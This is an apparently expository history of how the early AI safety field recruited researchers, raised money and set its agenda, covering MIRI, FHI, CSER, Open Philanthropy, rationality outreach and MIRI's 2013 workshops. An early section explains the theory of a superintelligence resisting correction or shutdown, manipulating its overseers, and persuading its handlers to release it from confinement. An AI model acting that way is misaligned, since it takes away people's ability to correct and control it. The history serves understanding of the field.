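# How the early AI safety research community recruited researchers, raised money and set its agenda

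## What the early field set out to do and who was in it

AI safety is the field of research on how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Its early organisers cared most about harm from machines more capable than people. In 2000 they had a single new charity in the United States. By 2019 the field had research groups at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, safety teams inside AI companies, and a foundation making grants of tens of millions of dollars. A small circle of philosophers, programmers, physicists and donors did much of the work of building the field between those years, and most of the evidence of how they did it comes from their own records.

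### The problem they wanted researchers for

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the central problem in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Nothing guarantees that such a machine will have decent goals. Its designers choose the goals, and the machine uses its intelligence to pursue whatever they chose. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because a well-meaning team made a mistake in designing its goals. It would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

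Correcting the mistake afterwards is hard because the machine judges every option by its current goal, including the option of letting someone change that goal. If its makers changed the goal, there would be fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to stop them, and since it is cleverer than they are, it may well succeed. Bostrom also used this reasoning to make a hopeful argument, that a machine that starts out caring about people will not choose to stop.

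*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) explains why two obvious repairs can fail. The makers could ask for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown, but the machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps recounting and can always use more of the planet to do so. They could also fit an off switch. If the machine's goal gives shutdown too low a value, the machine resists being switched off. If the value is too high, it tries to make its overseers press the switch. If the value makes the machine indifferent to shutdown, it can gamble recklessly, since it loses nothing by forcing a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly. Researchers later adopted the word "corrigible" for a system that its overseers can easily correct.

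Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer, with only a text link to the world, might persuade its handlers to release it. He cited as preliminary evidence the "AI box" role-plays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky played the machine twice in 2002, and both times the human gatekeeper let it out. These were only two conversations between people, so they are weak evidence about what a machine could do.

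The argument also assumes that the machine has a definite, explicit top goal. Bostrom limited his point about lasting goals to such machines, and granted that people, with their competing drives, may not have a goal of this kind. Burden similarly argues that human-level intelligence does not require maximising anything, since humans do not obviously do so, but that it is unclear whether the same holds for a superintelligence. The assumption probably also mattered for recruiting. Mathematicians and decision theorists (who study rational choice) already know how to analyse a machine that always picks the action scoring best against a fixed goal, and the founders looked for such people.

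The vocabulary changed over the years. Yudkowsky's early term was "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI designed to have humane goals and to keep them as it improves itself. Bostrom later wrote of "the control problem", and "AI control" in this early sense means getting very capable AI systems to do what their makers intend. Since about 2023, "AI control" has usually meant only monitoring and restricting AI systems so that they cannot do great damage even if their goals are bad. The older, broader aim is now usually called "alignment", which means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Burden's definition allows those intentions to be a single person's, an institution's or all of humanity's.

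### The organisations

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its stated mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the founders meant to build the AI as well as make it safe. MIRI, as the institute is now called, says that it originally aimed to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI and turned to alignment between 2000 and 2003; Burden finds the date of the change unclear. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, after selling its public conference, the Singularity Summit, to the similarly named Singularity University. MIRI (2013) said that it also chose the bland name to help with recruitment, because researchers had said that they could feel awkward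 working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, to study big-picture questions about human civilisation. AI was one of several interests. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) writes that FHI's first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement and that AI safety became a major focus only after 2010. Sandberg was an insider and warns that the history is not unbiased. The institute closed in April 2024, after Oxford's philosophy faculty declined to renew the remaining staff contracts.

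The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge grew, by its own account, out of a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011 between the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (CSER, 2021). The astronomer Martin Rees joined them, and in November 2012 the three announced a centre to study threats to human survival, including AI. They had no premises or long-term funding at that point, according to a 2013 progress note, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. Rees had been sceptical of talk of superintelligence, and Burden recalls that an earlier book of his placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, two of the best-known prophets of a coming "singularity", at or beyond the "visionary fringe".

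The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 May 2014 (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). The physicist Max Tegmark founded it with Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*). Its aim was to reduce the risks of powerful technologies such as AI and biotechnology. Its first large project was a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

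The funder Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, an arm of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By its own account, it took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, and it became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It aimed to find the causes and grants that do the most good per dollar, whatever the subject. When it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it dated its first work on AI safety to 2015 and claimed to have "jumpstarted" the field (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Singularity Institute was already fifteen years old by 2015, so the claim can only be about the field's growth.

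The early organisations shared founders and staff. Tallinn helped found both CSER and FLI, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director.

### A chronology, 2000 to 2019

Many of the smaller entries below follow Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*; the founding dates follow the organisations' own pages where these exist.

| Year | Events |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute. |
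| 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*, a first design framework. |
| 2003 | Bostrom publishes the paperclip example. |
| 2005 | The Singularity Institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Bostrom founds FHI. |
| 2006 | The Singularity Summits begin. The economist Robin Hanson starts the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky also writes. |
| 2008 | FHI holds a conference on global catastrophic risks, with Yudkowsky among the speakers. |
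| 2009 | A panel of AI researchers meets at Asilomar, California. |
| 2011 | FHI holds its first conference explicitly on AI. |
| 2012 | Price, Rees and Tallinn announce CSER. |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI. |
| 2014 | FLI launches. Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. |
| 2015 | FLI holds the Puerto Rico conference and a grants competition. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others found the research company OpenAI. |
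| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area. Machine-learning researchers publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. |
| 2017 | FLI holds a second conference, at Asilomar. |
| 2018 | FLI runs a second grants programme. MIRI announces that it will keep its research private by default. |
| 2019 | The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, opens with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. |

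### How small it was, and what Bostrom's book changed

In July 2015 Nate Soares, MIRI's new executive director, wrote in *An Astounding Year* that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment twelve months earlier. The post appeared the day before a fundraiser, when a low starting figure would make the field's growth look more impressive, but the other evidence does not suggest the field was much larger. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that FHI and MIRI were doing almost all of the work in 2014, on $1.75 million between them.

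Soares's figure of "fewer than five" needs a strict reading. FHI had hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. If both were still doing that work full-time in mid-2014, the figure allows for only two people at MIRI and nobody anywhere else. It presumably excludes the FHI staff who worked on long-range strategy and anyone who worked on the problem part-time or as a hobby.

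A larger omission was work done outside the community. The spending estimate excluded mainstream computer scientists who worked for other reasons on verification (proving that a program meets its specification), auditing or making systems transparent, as well as people working on near-term AI policy. A separate literature on machine ethics had its own symposium at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2005. Some of this work bears on whether people can control a machine. The count therefore covers only people who thought of themselves as working on superintelligence, and it is a poor guide to how much relevant science existed.

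Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* had just come out when Soares's twelve months began. Sandberg writes that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general in 2009, and that its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. An early manuscript circulated among participants at FHI's January 2011 conference, and a study group at the institute discussed the work in progress and produced its own papers. The finished book brought together a decade of arguments. These included the "orthogonality thesis", that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, and "instrumental convergence", that machines with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

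The book became a bestseller, and a year later Musk, Altman and Bill Gates were recommending it. FHI's income rose substantially. It is less clear how much the book contributed to the field's later growth. Soares considered the Puerto Rico conference the turning point. Burden says only that the publicity "may have contributed" to the surge in research and money. He also points to the success of deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks), which from 2012 gave people a separate reason to take advanced AI seriously. Because the book and this success came so close together, it is hard to say with much confidence what effect the book would have had if AI had progressed more slowly that decade.

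### What a new field needs

A research field needs people, money, shared problems, and places to meet and publish. According to Tallinn, the study of existential risk lacked funding, talent and reputation in 2011. Reputation mattered because academics need some confidence in a subject before they commit their careers to it. Universities and science agencies supplied very little of what the field needed at first, more because of their ordinary habits than because of hostility.

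According to Sandberg, academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline. FHI began with none of these. It was based at Oxford, but its founding money came from a private donor, James Martin, and its staff sought academic grants on other subjects to pay the bills. They wrote what the European Union's human-enhancement project required and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about. Academic expectations also affected hiring. Outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, and some recruits had to be people whose work the rest of the university would recognise. Science agencies were slow to fund the subject but did not rule it out. In January 2013, CSER and FHI applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme, with several eminent Cambridge figures attached, and got through two rounds.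 In mid-2015, MIRI was still in talks with the US National Science Foundation about extending NSF funding to the subject.

The field also lacked shared research problems. A mathematician convinced by the paperclip argument in 2003 would have found no theorems to prove in Bostrom's paper. *Creating Friendly AI* was longer and more technical, but Yudkowsky came to regard most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete. MIRI was more than fourteen years old when it wrote its overview papers on a technical agenda, for the Puerto Rico conference. AI practitioners doubted that AI safety had any real science in it, and FHI's researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences, though these offered few natural venues for their work. By Soares's account, AAAI held its first workshop on safety and ethics in 2015. Two other major AI conferences, IJCAI and NIPS, scheduled their first sessions on AI safety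 the same year.

Each of these gaps made the others harder to fill, because funders wanted a track record, which took paid researchers, and researchers wanted problems that colleagues would respect and somewhere to publish the answers. The founders could not start with a department or a grant, so they started with what they could do for little money. In April 2003 Yudkowsky posted an update to SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superintelligent AI and the far future. He wrote that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book about rationality to attract them.

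## Finding recruits through online writing, public summits and rationality courses

Yudkowsky's 2003 plan to attract programmers with a book about rationality followed from what he thought the work required. In a July 2001 mailing-list reply, he said a part-time volunteer could take on any piece of the program that was cleanly separate from the rest. But he expected the AI itself to need "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team". On this view, a large staff of merely good programmers would not help much, and the institute needed a few exceptional people. A job advertisement was unlikely to find them, because almost nobody with the right abilities had heard of the problem. The institute had to reach them through something they would read for its own sake, and bring up AI later.

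Oliver Habryka, who ran the website LessWrong and helped manage a pool of charitable donations, explained why the community chose rationality, meaning the skill of forming accurate beliefs and acting sensibly on them. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on one round of grants, he argued that the early arguments about AI risk were hard to test by experiment and sounded weird to many educated people. He said they gained ground only among people practised at judging long chains of abstract reasoning, so somebody had to assemble such people first. Habryka was writing as an insider and with hindsight. A sceptic could say the same process selected the people most disposed to accept the conclusion, and it is hard to see what in the recruitment record would settle the matter.

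The SL4 list reached people who were already curious. On 8 May 2003, eight days after Yudkowsky's update, Norm Wilson introduced himself to the list in a message titled *JOIN* (2003), after several years of reading without posting. Wilson had founded a small software company, and had discovered the subject by clicking a Yahoo link labelled "What is the meaning of life?" He now wanted to contribute in his own field. The Singularity Institute could offer such people mostly volunteer work. A year later, its newsletter *The SIAI Voice* (2004) appealed for web designers, writers and people who could raise the search ranking of 3 Laws Unsafe, a site created in response to that summer's film *I, Robot*. The newsletter also sought major donors to match $10,000 in gifts for Yudkowsky's research.

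People who hoped to build the AI had a separate list, "seedaiwannabees" (a "seed AI" is one that improves itself). Some of them shared Yudkowsky's view of teams. In a message that Justin Corwin (2005) forwarded to SL4, one member was "skeptical about the real value of a large implementation team". Later, in the LessWrong discussion of *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, one reader raised a weakness of a tiny team. The reader understood the plan to be one philosophical thinker of Yudkowsky's type surrounded by mathematicians, and asked who would catch that person's mistakes. The reader thought that if the institute could not find a second such thinker, that was reason enough not to build the team.

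### The essays and LessWrong

According to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky published *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning*, a tutorial on how evidence should change a probability, in 2003. He began writing for *Overcoming Bias* in 2006 and moved in 2009 to LessWrong, a new site where readers could publish too. His essays from this period, known as the Sequences, cover cognitive biases, probability, scientific method and why a machine's goals need not resemble a human's. Readers who came for the psychology would encounter the AI argument partway through. When GiveWell (2011) interviewed the institute that February, Yudkowsky was still working on two books about rationality. MIRI published the collected essays as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* in 2015.

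The readers were mostly people who liked arguing about ideas online, and the institute used the site to seek recruits and donations. Staff posted calls for visiting fellows, and a December 2010 post publicised a $125,000 fundraising challenge.

The number of researchers this produced is harder to determine. After several years, one LessWrong reader complained that the essays had apparently not yet produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. The outreach mainly took up Yudkowsky's time, and he was also the institute's chief researcher. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, by its executive director Luke Muehlhauser, the institute focused more on outreach than on research from 2006 to early 2013.

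These efforts did attract unpaid collaborators. In March 2010 the institute held a workshop on decision theory, which led to a mailing list. According to Muehlhauser, much of the later progress on how an agent should choose when others can predict or copy its reasoning came from that list. Most of that progress was made by people who were not on the institute's staff, such as Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, and much of the work took place on LessWrong. This help was valuable to a charity with almost no research budget, but it fell far short of the dedicated team Yudkowsky had wanted.

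LessWrong later worked more as its founders had hoped in the case of Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science. He posted reviews of mathematics textbooks he had read, asked readers what to study next and shared his early ideas for criticism. He then devised a way to measure how much an AI system disturbs its surroundings, and worked on the subject with DeepMind's safety team. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 in 2019. Habryka wanted many others to follow the same path. He doubted that Turner's line of research would solve the central problems, but relied on the judgment of other researchers who thought more highly of it.

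### The Singularity Summits

The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006 and repeated the event every year until 2012. The talks, on AI and the future of technology, drew well-known thinkers and a general audience, and anyone could attend by buying a ticket. The institute hoped some attendees would later give money, join the community or make introductions.

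MIRI (2013) wrote in its strategy for that year that its outreach, especially the Summits, had brought its mission to "thousands of people" and substantially enlarged its network. It did not say how many of them became researchers or donors. The institute's best-known early backer, the investor Peter Thiel, did not come to it through the Summits, since he had led a $100,000 matching campaign for it the winter before the first one.

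By 2013 MIRI's managers doubted that more outreach was worth much. FHI and CSER had begun to do it too, with the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge, which MIRI could not match. MIRI cut its own outreach and turned to mathematical research. Muehlhauser thought the institute had by then done enough movement-building to make the change. He may have been right, but there is no record of what Summit attendees did next, so nobody can check whether the Summits had done their job or failed.

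### The visiting fellows

In the summer of 2009 the institute tried a more intensive approach, and fifteen LessWrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, California. Anna Salamon (2009) wrote in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, posted on LessWrong, that they moved in "with whiteboards, existential risk-reducing projects, and the ambition to learn and do". That December she began taking fellows all year round, and a quick email was enough to start an application. The institute paid for room, board and, where necessary, airfare, but gave no other stipend. Those terms presumably suited students and people between jobs much better than anyone with a career or a family.

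Fellows worked on the institute's projects, and Salamon also invited them to "consider long term life paths", so part of the stay was spent discussing careers. She wrote that working with this group had felt like learning to think. In the comments on a second call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, posted in May 2010, one fellow linked to a diary of the stay, which included thoughts on what to do with life afterwards, and another reported having learned "a hell of a lot". Fellows who had chosen both to come and to comment were likely to be pleased. Muehlhauser's list of the institute's Friendly AI research up to 2012 does not include the fellowship, but it covers only technical and philosophical work, and many of the fellows' projects were of other kinds.

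### CFAR and SPARC

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) took over teaching rationality when it split from the institute in 2012. Its main product was an introductory workshop where participants practised techniques for thinking and getting things done. In one technique, "double crux", two people who disagree look for a claim that would change either person's mind if that person turned out to be wrong about it, then argue about that claim instead.

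The fullest assessment of the workshops as a recruiting method is Habryka's, in the Long-Term Future Fund report. He worked in the same building as CFAR and was technically its employee at the time, because it handled LessWrong's administration. He credited the workshops with spreading common standards of argument and making some participants better at their jobs. He also thought they had turned many passive members of the community into people with strong social ties to those working on existential risk. Many of the participants who improved most were already working on such risks. If he is right, CFAR mainly deepened the commitment of people who had already found the community through the essays or friends.

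Habryka was less sure about CFAR's future. He said that all of its founding staff had left or stepped back, though he later became unsure whether this was true of Salamon, the executive director. The remaining staff seemed to him more interested in personal productivity than in truth-seeking, and not very excited by the introductory workshops. He still recommended giving CFAR $150,000, largely because it might otherwise have had to let staff go. CFAR had cancelled its autumn fundraiser after making what it considered significant mistakes involving a panel it had set up for community disputes.

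Open Philanthropy had already criticised CFAR's management in a grant page quoted by Timelines Wiki, which said it had seen "only limited improvements" over two years. The possible exception was a summer programme that CFAR ran for MIRI in 2015, which Open Philanthropy understood to have been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". Unlike the general workshops, that programme was run for an employer with vacancies to fill.

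SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, and its European counterpart, ESPR, ran rationality courses for mathematically gifted school students. The courses lasted long enough for students to form friendships and argue about ideas. Students did not have to commit to anything, and any effect on the field would take years to appear. *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* reports that a "decent number" of alumni of the two programmes went on to work directly on problems that effective altruists consider most important, whereas another schools project, SHIC, failed to gain traction. It recommends spending weeks or months with a few promising students over brief contact with many, but acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether the programmes caused their alumni's choices. Students who are selected for exceptional mathematical ability, and who choose to spend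 part of a summer on rationality, might well have found the field without SPARC.

### The novel and the olympiad medallists

Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* also served as a recruiting tool. He published it free online in instalments between February 2010 and March 2015. In his version, Harry has had a scientific upbringing and investigates magic by forming and testing hypotheses. The story gives readers enough clues to work out the plot before the characters do. Habryka estimated that it had at least hundreds of thousands of readers, and it had more reviews than any other Harry Potter story on the largest fan-fiction site.

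Readers who wanted more could go on to LessWrong, and some built their own communities. Russian enthusiasts translated the book and raised money from the public to distribute more than 7,000 printed copies. A team in Moscow ran Kocherga, a café and meeting place whose events drew about 100 people a week. The Long-Term Future Fund gave the team $50,000 in 2019, although Habryka knew of no major insights or unusually talented people that had come out of the Russian community. He suspected that he was missing them because of the language barrier.

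In the same round Mikhail Yagudin applied for $28,000 to give printed copies to contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. He planned to give them to about 650 recipients, at about $43 each. The fund's managers recommended the grant, but a private donor paid for it before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's payments, had reached a decision. People often misremember it as a grant that the fund made.

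Habryka made three arguments for the grant. First, he wrote that a substantial number of the community's leading people had come in through the book, including some of that round's grantees and some of the fund's managers. He also thought it taught scientific thinking unusually well by showing a mind at work from the inside. Second, he thought olympiad contestants were the right readers because they are highly intelligent and young enough not to have chosen a university or a career. Third, he thought Yagudin's team could deliver the books. He did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him, but he was reassured by the team's contacts with SPARC and with the people behind the Russian printing.

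The evidence for the first step is weaker than it looks. That many insiders loved the book shows that it can recruit, but the rate matters too, and to estimate it one would need to know what became of the hundreds of thousands of other readers. If most of them enjoyed the story and moved on, 650 copies might bring in nobody. (They might still be worth $28,000, if a single recruit were valuable enough, and that is roughly the bet that the founders had been making since 2001.)

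When Habryka published his reasons for the grant, one reader wrote a long objection. The critic argued that effective altruists promise donors "evidence and careful analysis" and that this grant had neither. For recruiting, the critic said, there were cheaper books that actually explained effective altruism, and a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free. The critic also thought olympiad contestants were the people who least needed to be taught reasoning, and feared that a newcomer who came across the grant would lose faith in the movement.

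Habryka replied that he wanted the contestants to think better and to think about the long-term future, not to join a community, and that trying to persuade school students to join one would be wrong. He said he had seen at SPARC that contest mathematics does not teach the kind of judgement he had in mind. He also pointed out that the organisers had agreed to hand out this book because some of them had read and liked it, and that they would probably have treated the alternatives as advocacy. Yagudin added that he had promised the organisers nothing and had only asked whether they would accept the books if he found a sponsor.

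The practical reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but the denial of any recruiting aim fits badly with the rest of the file.

Habryka's first argument for the book was the number of people it had brought into the community, and Yagudin proposed in his application to include a leaflet about effective altruism and rationality. Yagudin also said that his group had not approached the organisers as effective altruists, because he was wary of the risk to the movement's reputation. The published case includes no plan to find out what the recipients did later, so the fund could not learn much from the grant about whether the method works.

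In an earlier LessWrong discussion of where the institute should look for talent, a former informatics olympiad contestant, by then a doctoral student, warned that skill at small, well-defined problems does not necessarily carry over to research. A researcher has to guess which directions will be fruitful and build up a body of work over years. Olympiads select for something valuable, but the early field had few well-defined problems, so the ability to choose and pursue long-term directions was unusually important.

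### What people said had brought them in

A survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020 provides better evidence than anecdotes about a single book. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the subjects as people doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the far future. In practice this meant AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the movement itself, so the results are not about AI safety alone. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whom its staff and advisers judged to have especially valuable careers ahead of them, and 217 answered. It paid each of them $200 to fill in a form that took about three hours.

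By Open Philanthropy's count, a personal contact played some part in 79 of the 217 first encounters with effective altruism or neighbouring ideas, or 36%. These introductions came from many different people, none of whom had introduced more than two respondents. A personal contact was also the most common answer in Rethink Priorities' 2020 EA Survey, a much larger and open survey, where 16% of 1,912 respondents chose it. The two percentages are not comparable, because Open Philanthropy's 36% includes cases where a friend only recommended something to read. LessWrong and the Harry Potter novel accounted for a somewhat larger share of first encounters in Open Philanthropy's selected group than in the open survey.

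The survey also asked what had most increased the respondents' expected positive impact on the world. Open Philanthropy scored the answers in four ways, and Yudkowsky's writings came near the top on most of them, along with those of Bostrom and Singer, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, FHI and local effective altruism groups. CFAR and LessWrong did well on some measures and much less well on others. These rankings can rest on few answers. Fewer than 16 respondents named CFAR among the most important factors in their lives, which was enough for fourth place on one unweighted count.

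The answers also depended on how the question was asked. In a sample of 50 forms, about a fifth of respondents named one organisation or book unprompted, then preferred one they had not mentioned when they saw a list. Respondents also knew that a major funder would read their answers and see their names.

Organisations, writings and forums associated with the rationality community drew negative reactions more often than the others did, even where their overall score was high. The true rate is probably higher because, as Rose points out, the survey mostly covers success stories, and anyone whom a workshop or website had driven away altogether would not have been invited. Most of the influences it recorded date from 2015 to 2018, and the median respondent first encountered the ideas in 2015, three years after the last Summit under the institute's sole management. A poor showing for the Summits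 or the visiting fellows would therefore be very weak evidence that they had little influence.

The results on age gave some support to programmes like SPARC. The median respondent had first heard of the ideas at 20, and Open Philanthropy found that respondents on average thought 16 would have been best, often because they would then have chosen a different subject at university. People who have built a career on an idea may overestimate how readily they would have taken to it at school. Rose made some allowance for this and still became more hopeful about outreach to teenagers.

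The survey allowed a rough test of the founders' belief in a few exceptional people. Open Philanthropy's advisers confidentially gave each respondent a number for the expected value of their career. Most of the numbers were below 100, and a few were far higher. If the most valuable recruits had come in by a different route, the rankings should have changed a lot when the analysts gave those people extra weight. They changed only moderately, and whatever had helped many respondents had usually helped the highly rated ones too. The clearest exception was OpenAI, which employed some of the highly rated respondents. These results suggest that the field did not need a separate way to recruit exceptional people, but the test is weak because the numbers were quick guesses by people close to the funder and favoured respondents who had been around long enough to have something to show.

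## MIRI's research workshops for mathematicians

Essays, talks and courses brought people to MIRI, but its managers learned little from them about who could do the research. In November 2012, MIRI, then still called the Singularity Institute, tried a more direct method: Yudkowsky and three visitors spent a week in Berkeley working on one problem in mathematical logic. Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley arrived with an idea for a probabilistic system that could reason about the truth of its own statements. In an account that Muehlhauser reprinted in MIRI's April 2013 newsletter, Yudkowsky wrote that the group proved that version after version of the idea could not work, until one looked as if it might. The week went better than the managers had expected, and within a few months they had reorganised the institute around workshops of this kind.

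### Why mathematics

In its strategy for 2013, MIRI separated the philosophical problems of Friendly AI from the mathematical ones, which a mathematician could start on at once. Nobody could yet precisely state the philosophical problems, such as how to work out what people's values would become if they thought them through. MIRI hoped to turn these into mathematical problems over time, as Claude Shannon had done with questions about information.

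Recruiting was a large part of the reason. To contribute to research on the strategy of AI risk, academics first had to accept several disputed assumptions, such as the orthogonality thesis. Mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand a precisely stated problem, and might work on it because it interested them, even if they didn't share MIRI's worries. Muehlhauser's favourite evidence was that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of the November result within hours after it appeared online. This suggested that good mathematicians would look at such work, but it was much weaker evidence that they would take it up. Gowers is not on any of MIRI's attendance lists.

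Muehlhauser gave further reasons that October, in a discussion that Open Philanthropy later posted as *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. He said that technical problems attracted very clever people more easily than strategic ones did, and that he wanted those people to think about strategy as well. He was recruiting workshop participants into a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He also expected that trying to design safe systems would teach MIRI things about the risk that it could not work out "from a philosopher's chair". Yudkowsky's reason was that civilisation was not handling the problem, so MIRI should do the work itself.

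MIRI ran short workshops instead of hiring researchers straight away because it had little money and was unsure how to produce this kind of research efficiently. The workshops let it try different people, problems and formats without committing to anyone. It expected each workshop after April 2013 to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000, so four of them would cost less than most researchers earn in a year.

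### How a workshop ran

Anyone with a strong mathematics background could apply. In its notice for the July 2013 workshop, MIRI asked people to apply even if the dates did not suit them, because it told applicants about later workshops long before it announced them publicly. It also published a page of recommended courses for people who needed more mathematics first.

Every workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials on that week's open problems. Seven visitors came for the first day only. The others stayed and worked in groups, sometimes on a single idea, as in November 2012, and sometimes on finding better problems. At the September workshop on decision theory, participants spent part of the week brainstorming questions precise enough to work on.

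Writing up the results was slow. Yudkowsky brought a draft paper on self-modifying systems to the April workshop, revised much of it because of progress made there, and published it in June. The paper took about two months of researchers' time. In December the participants tried writing during the workshop and in the days just after it, while the results "still feel fresh and exciting", as *Results from MIRI's December workshop* puts it. They produced seven short reports.

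MIRI then invited some participants back. All nine people at its workshop in May 2014 had been to an earlier one. It also sponsored local meetings, called MIRIx workshops, where people could study the problems without travelling to Berkeley. In *MIRIxUW workshop report*, Eisenstat (2015) described one where four participants looked over three technical papers and discussed what was interesting or confusing. Three months later Sam Eisenstat attended a MIRI workshop in Berkeley, and by November 2017 MIRI was listing him as one of its researchers.

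The table combines the attendance lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops* with Muehlhauser's review of 2013.

| Workshop | Length | Participants | Subject | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012, Berkeley | One week | 4 | How a self-modifying system can trust its own reasoning | A probabilistic way round a classic limit on defining truth |
| April 2013, Berkeley | Three weeks | 12 | As many open problems as possible | Progress on three problems, and a paper on cooperation between programs |
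| July 2013, Berkeley | One week | 8 | Self-trust, and probabilities for unproved mathematical claims | A negative result, which the participant Abram Demski described in a blog post |
| September 2013, Berkeley | One week | 11 | Decision theory | New test problems and some progress on formalising one theory |
| November 2013, Oxford | One week | 11 | As in July | Partial results that the December group developed |
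| December 2013, Berkeley | One week | 13 | As in July | Seven short technical reports |

The last three workshops were larger than MIRI had planned, so they probably cost more than $5,000 each. MIRI (2013) had intended to have twelve people for the first nine days of the long April workshop and only the four from November for the rest, but five people stayed for all three weeks. Muehlhauser used the workshop to find out which problems were tractable and which people could help. Later workshops were shorter and had narrower subjects, but Muehlhauser judged that July's made less progress per day than April's, so the narrower format may not have worked better.

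### Who applied and who came

The application form went live in June 2013, and by the end of the year MIRI had received 227 applications, excluding spam and people it considered clearly incapable of mathematical research. Staff had judged 60 applicants promising, 23 of whom attended a workshop that year, and were still processing 47 applications. The 2013 workshops had 35 participating researchers, and Muehlhauser expected to hire two of them in the first half of 2014.

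The 35 participants include the 12 who came in April, two months before the form existed, so these numbers do not trace a single group from 227 applicants to two hires. One of those 12 was Yudkowsky, whom MIRI already employed. The 47 unprocessed applications could still have included promising people, so the best estimate of the acceptance rate is 60 out of the 180 processed, or one in three. Some promising applicants may also have been waiting for a later workshop.

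According to the attendance lists, 23 people came to their first workshop between July and December, the same as the number of successful applicants. This may be a coincidence, but if they are the same people, MIRI probably had everyone fill in the form, including those it had already decided to invite. MIRI had had little or no previous contact with about half of the 23, so it found perhaps a dozen new researchers in seven months through the form or the announcements that pointed to it.

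The two expected hires, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, had come by different routes. At the end of 2013 Yudkowsky was MIRI's only full-time researcher, and a year later the research team consisted of the three of them. Fallenstein had attended the April workshop, before the form was available. Soares worked at Google and studied mathematics from several textbooks on MIRI's course page. In *Grants and fundraisers* he writes that he attended his first workshop in December 2013 and was offered a job soon afterwards. The course page had prompted only about a dozen people to contact MIRI by the end of 2013, but it helped train Soares, who became the institute's next leader.

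Muehlhauser wrote that almost all the participants were under 30 and had published little. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, of which nine were in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science and one in philosophy with computer science. Only three participants held a university post at assistant professor level or above, and only three were women. When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were to have come, the median score was 8.5 out of 10. MIRI had chosen them for their interest in the problems, so a high score was likely.

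Within three years, four of the eleven visitors to the April workshop had become full-time researchers at MIRI. Besides Fallenstein, MIRI hired Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, all three in 2015. MIRI had gathered the group through its existing contacts, without an open call, and no later workshop did as well. Other participants contributed more to the field elsewhere. Christiano was working at OpenAI by 2017, and Jan Leike, who came to the Oxford workshop from the University of Freiburg, later led alignment research at OpenAI. It is unclear how much the workshops influenced those careers, since Christiano, at least, was already deeply involved.

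### What the first year taught Muehlhauser

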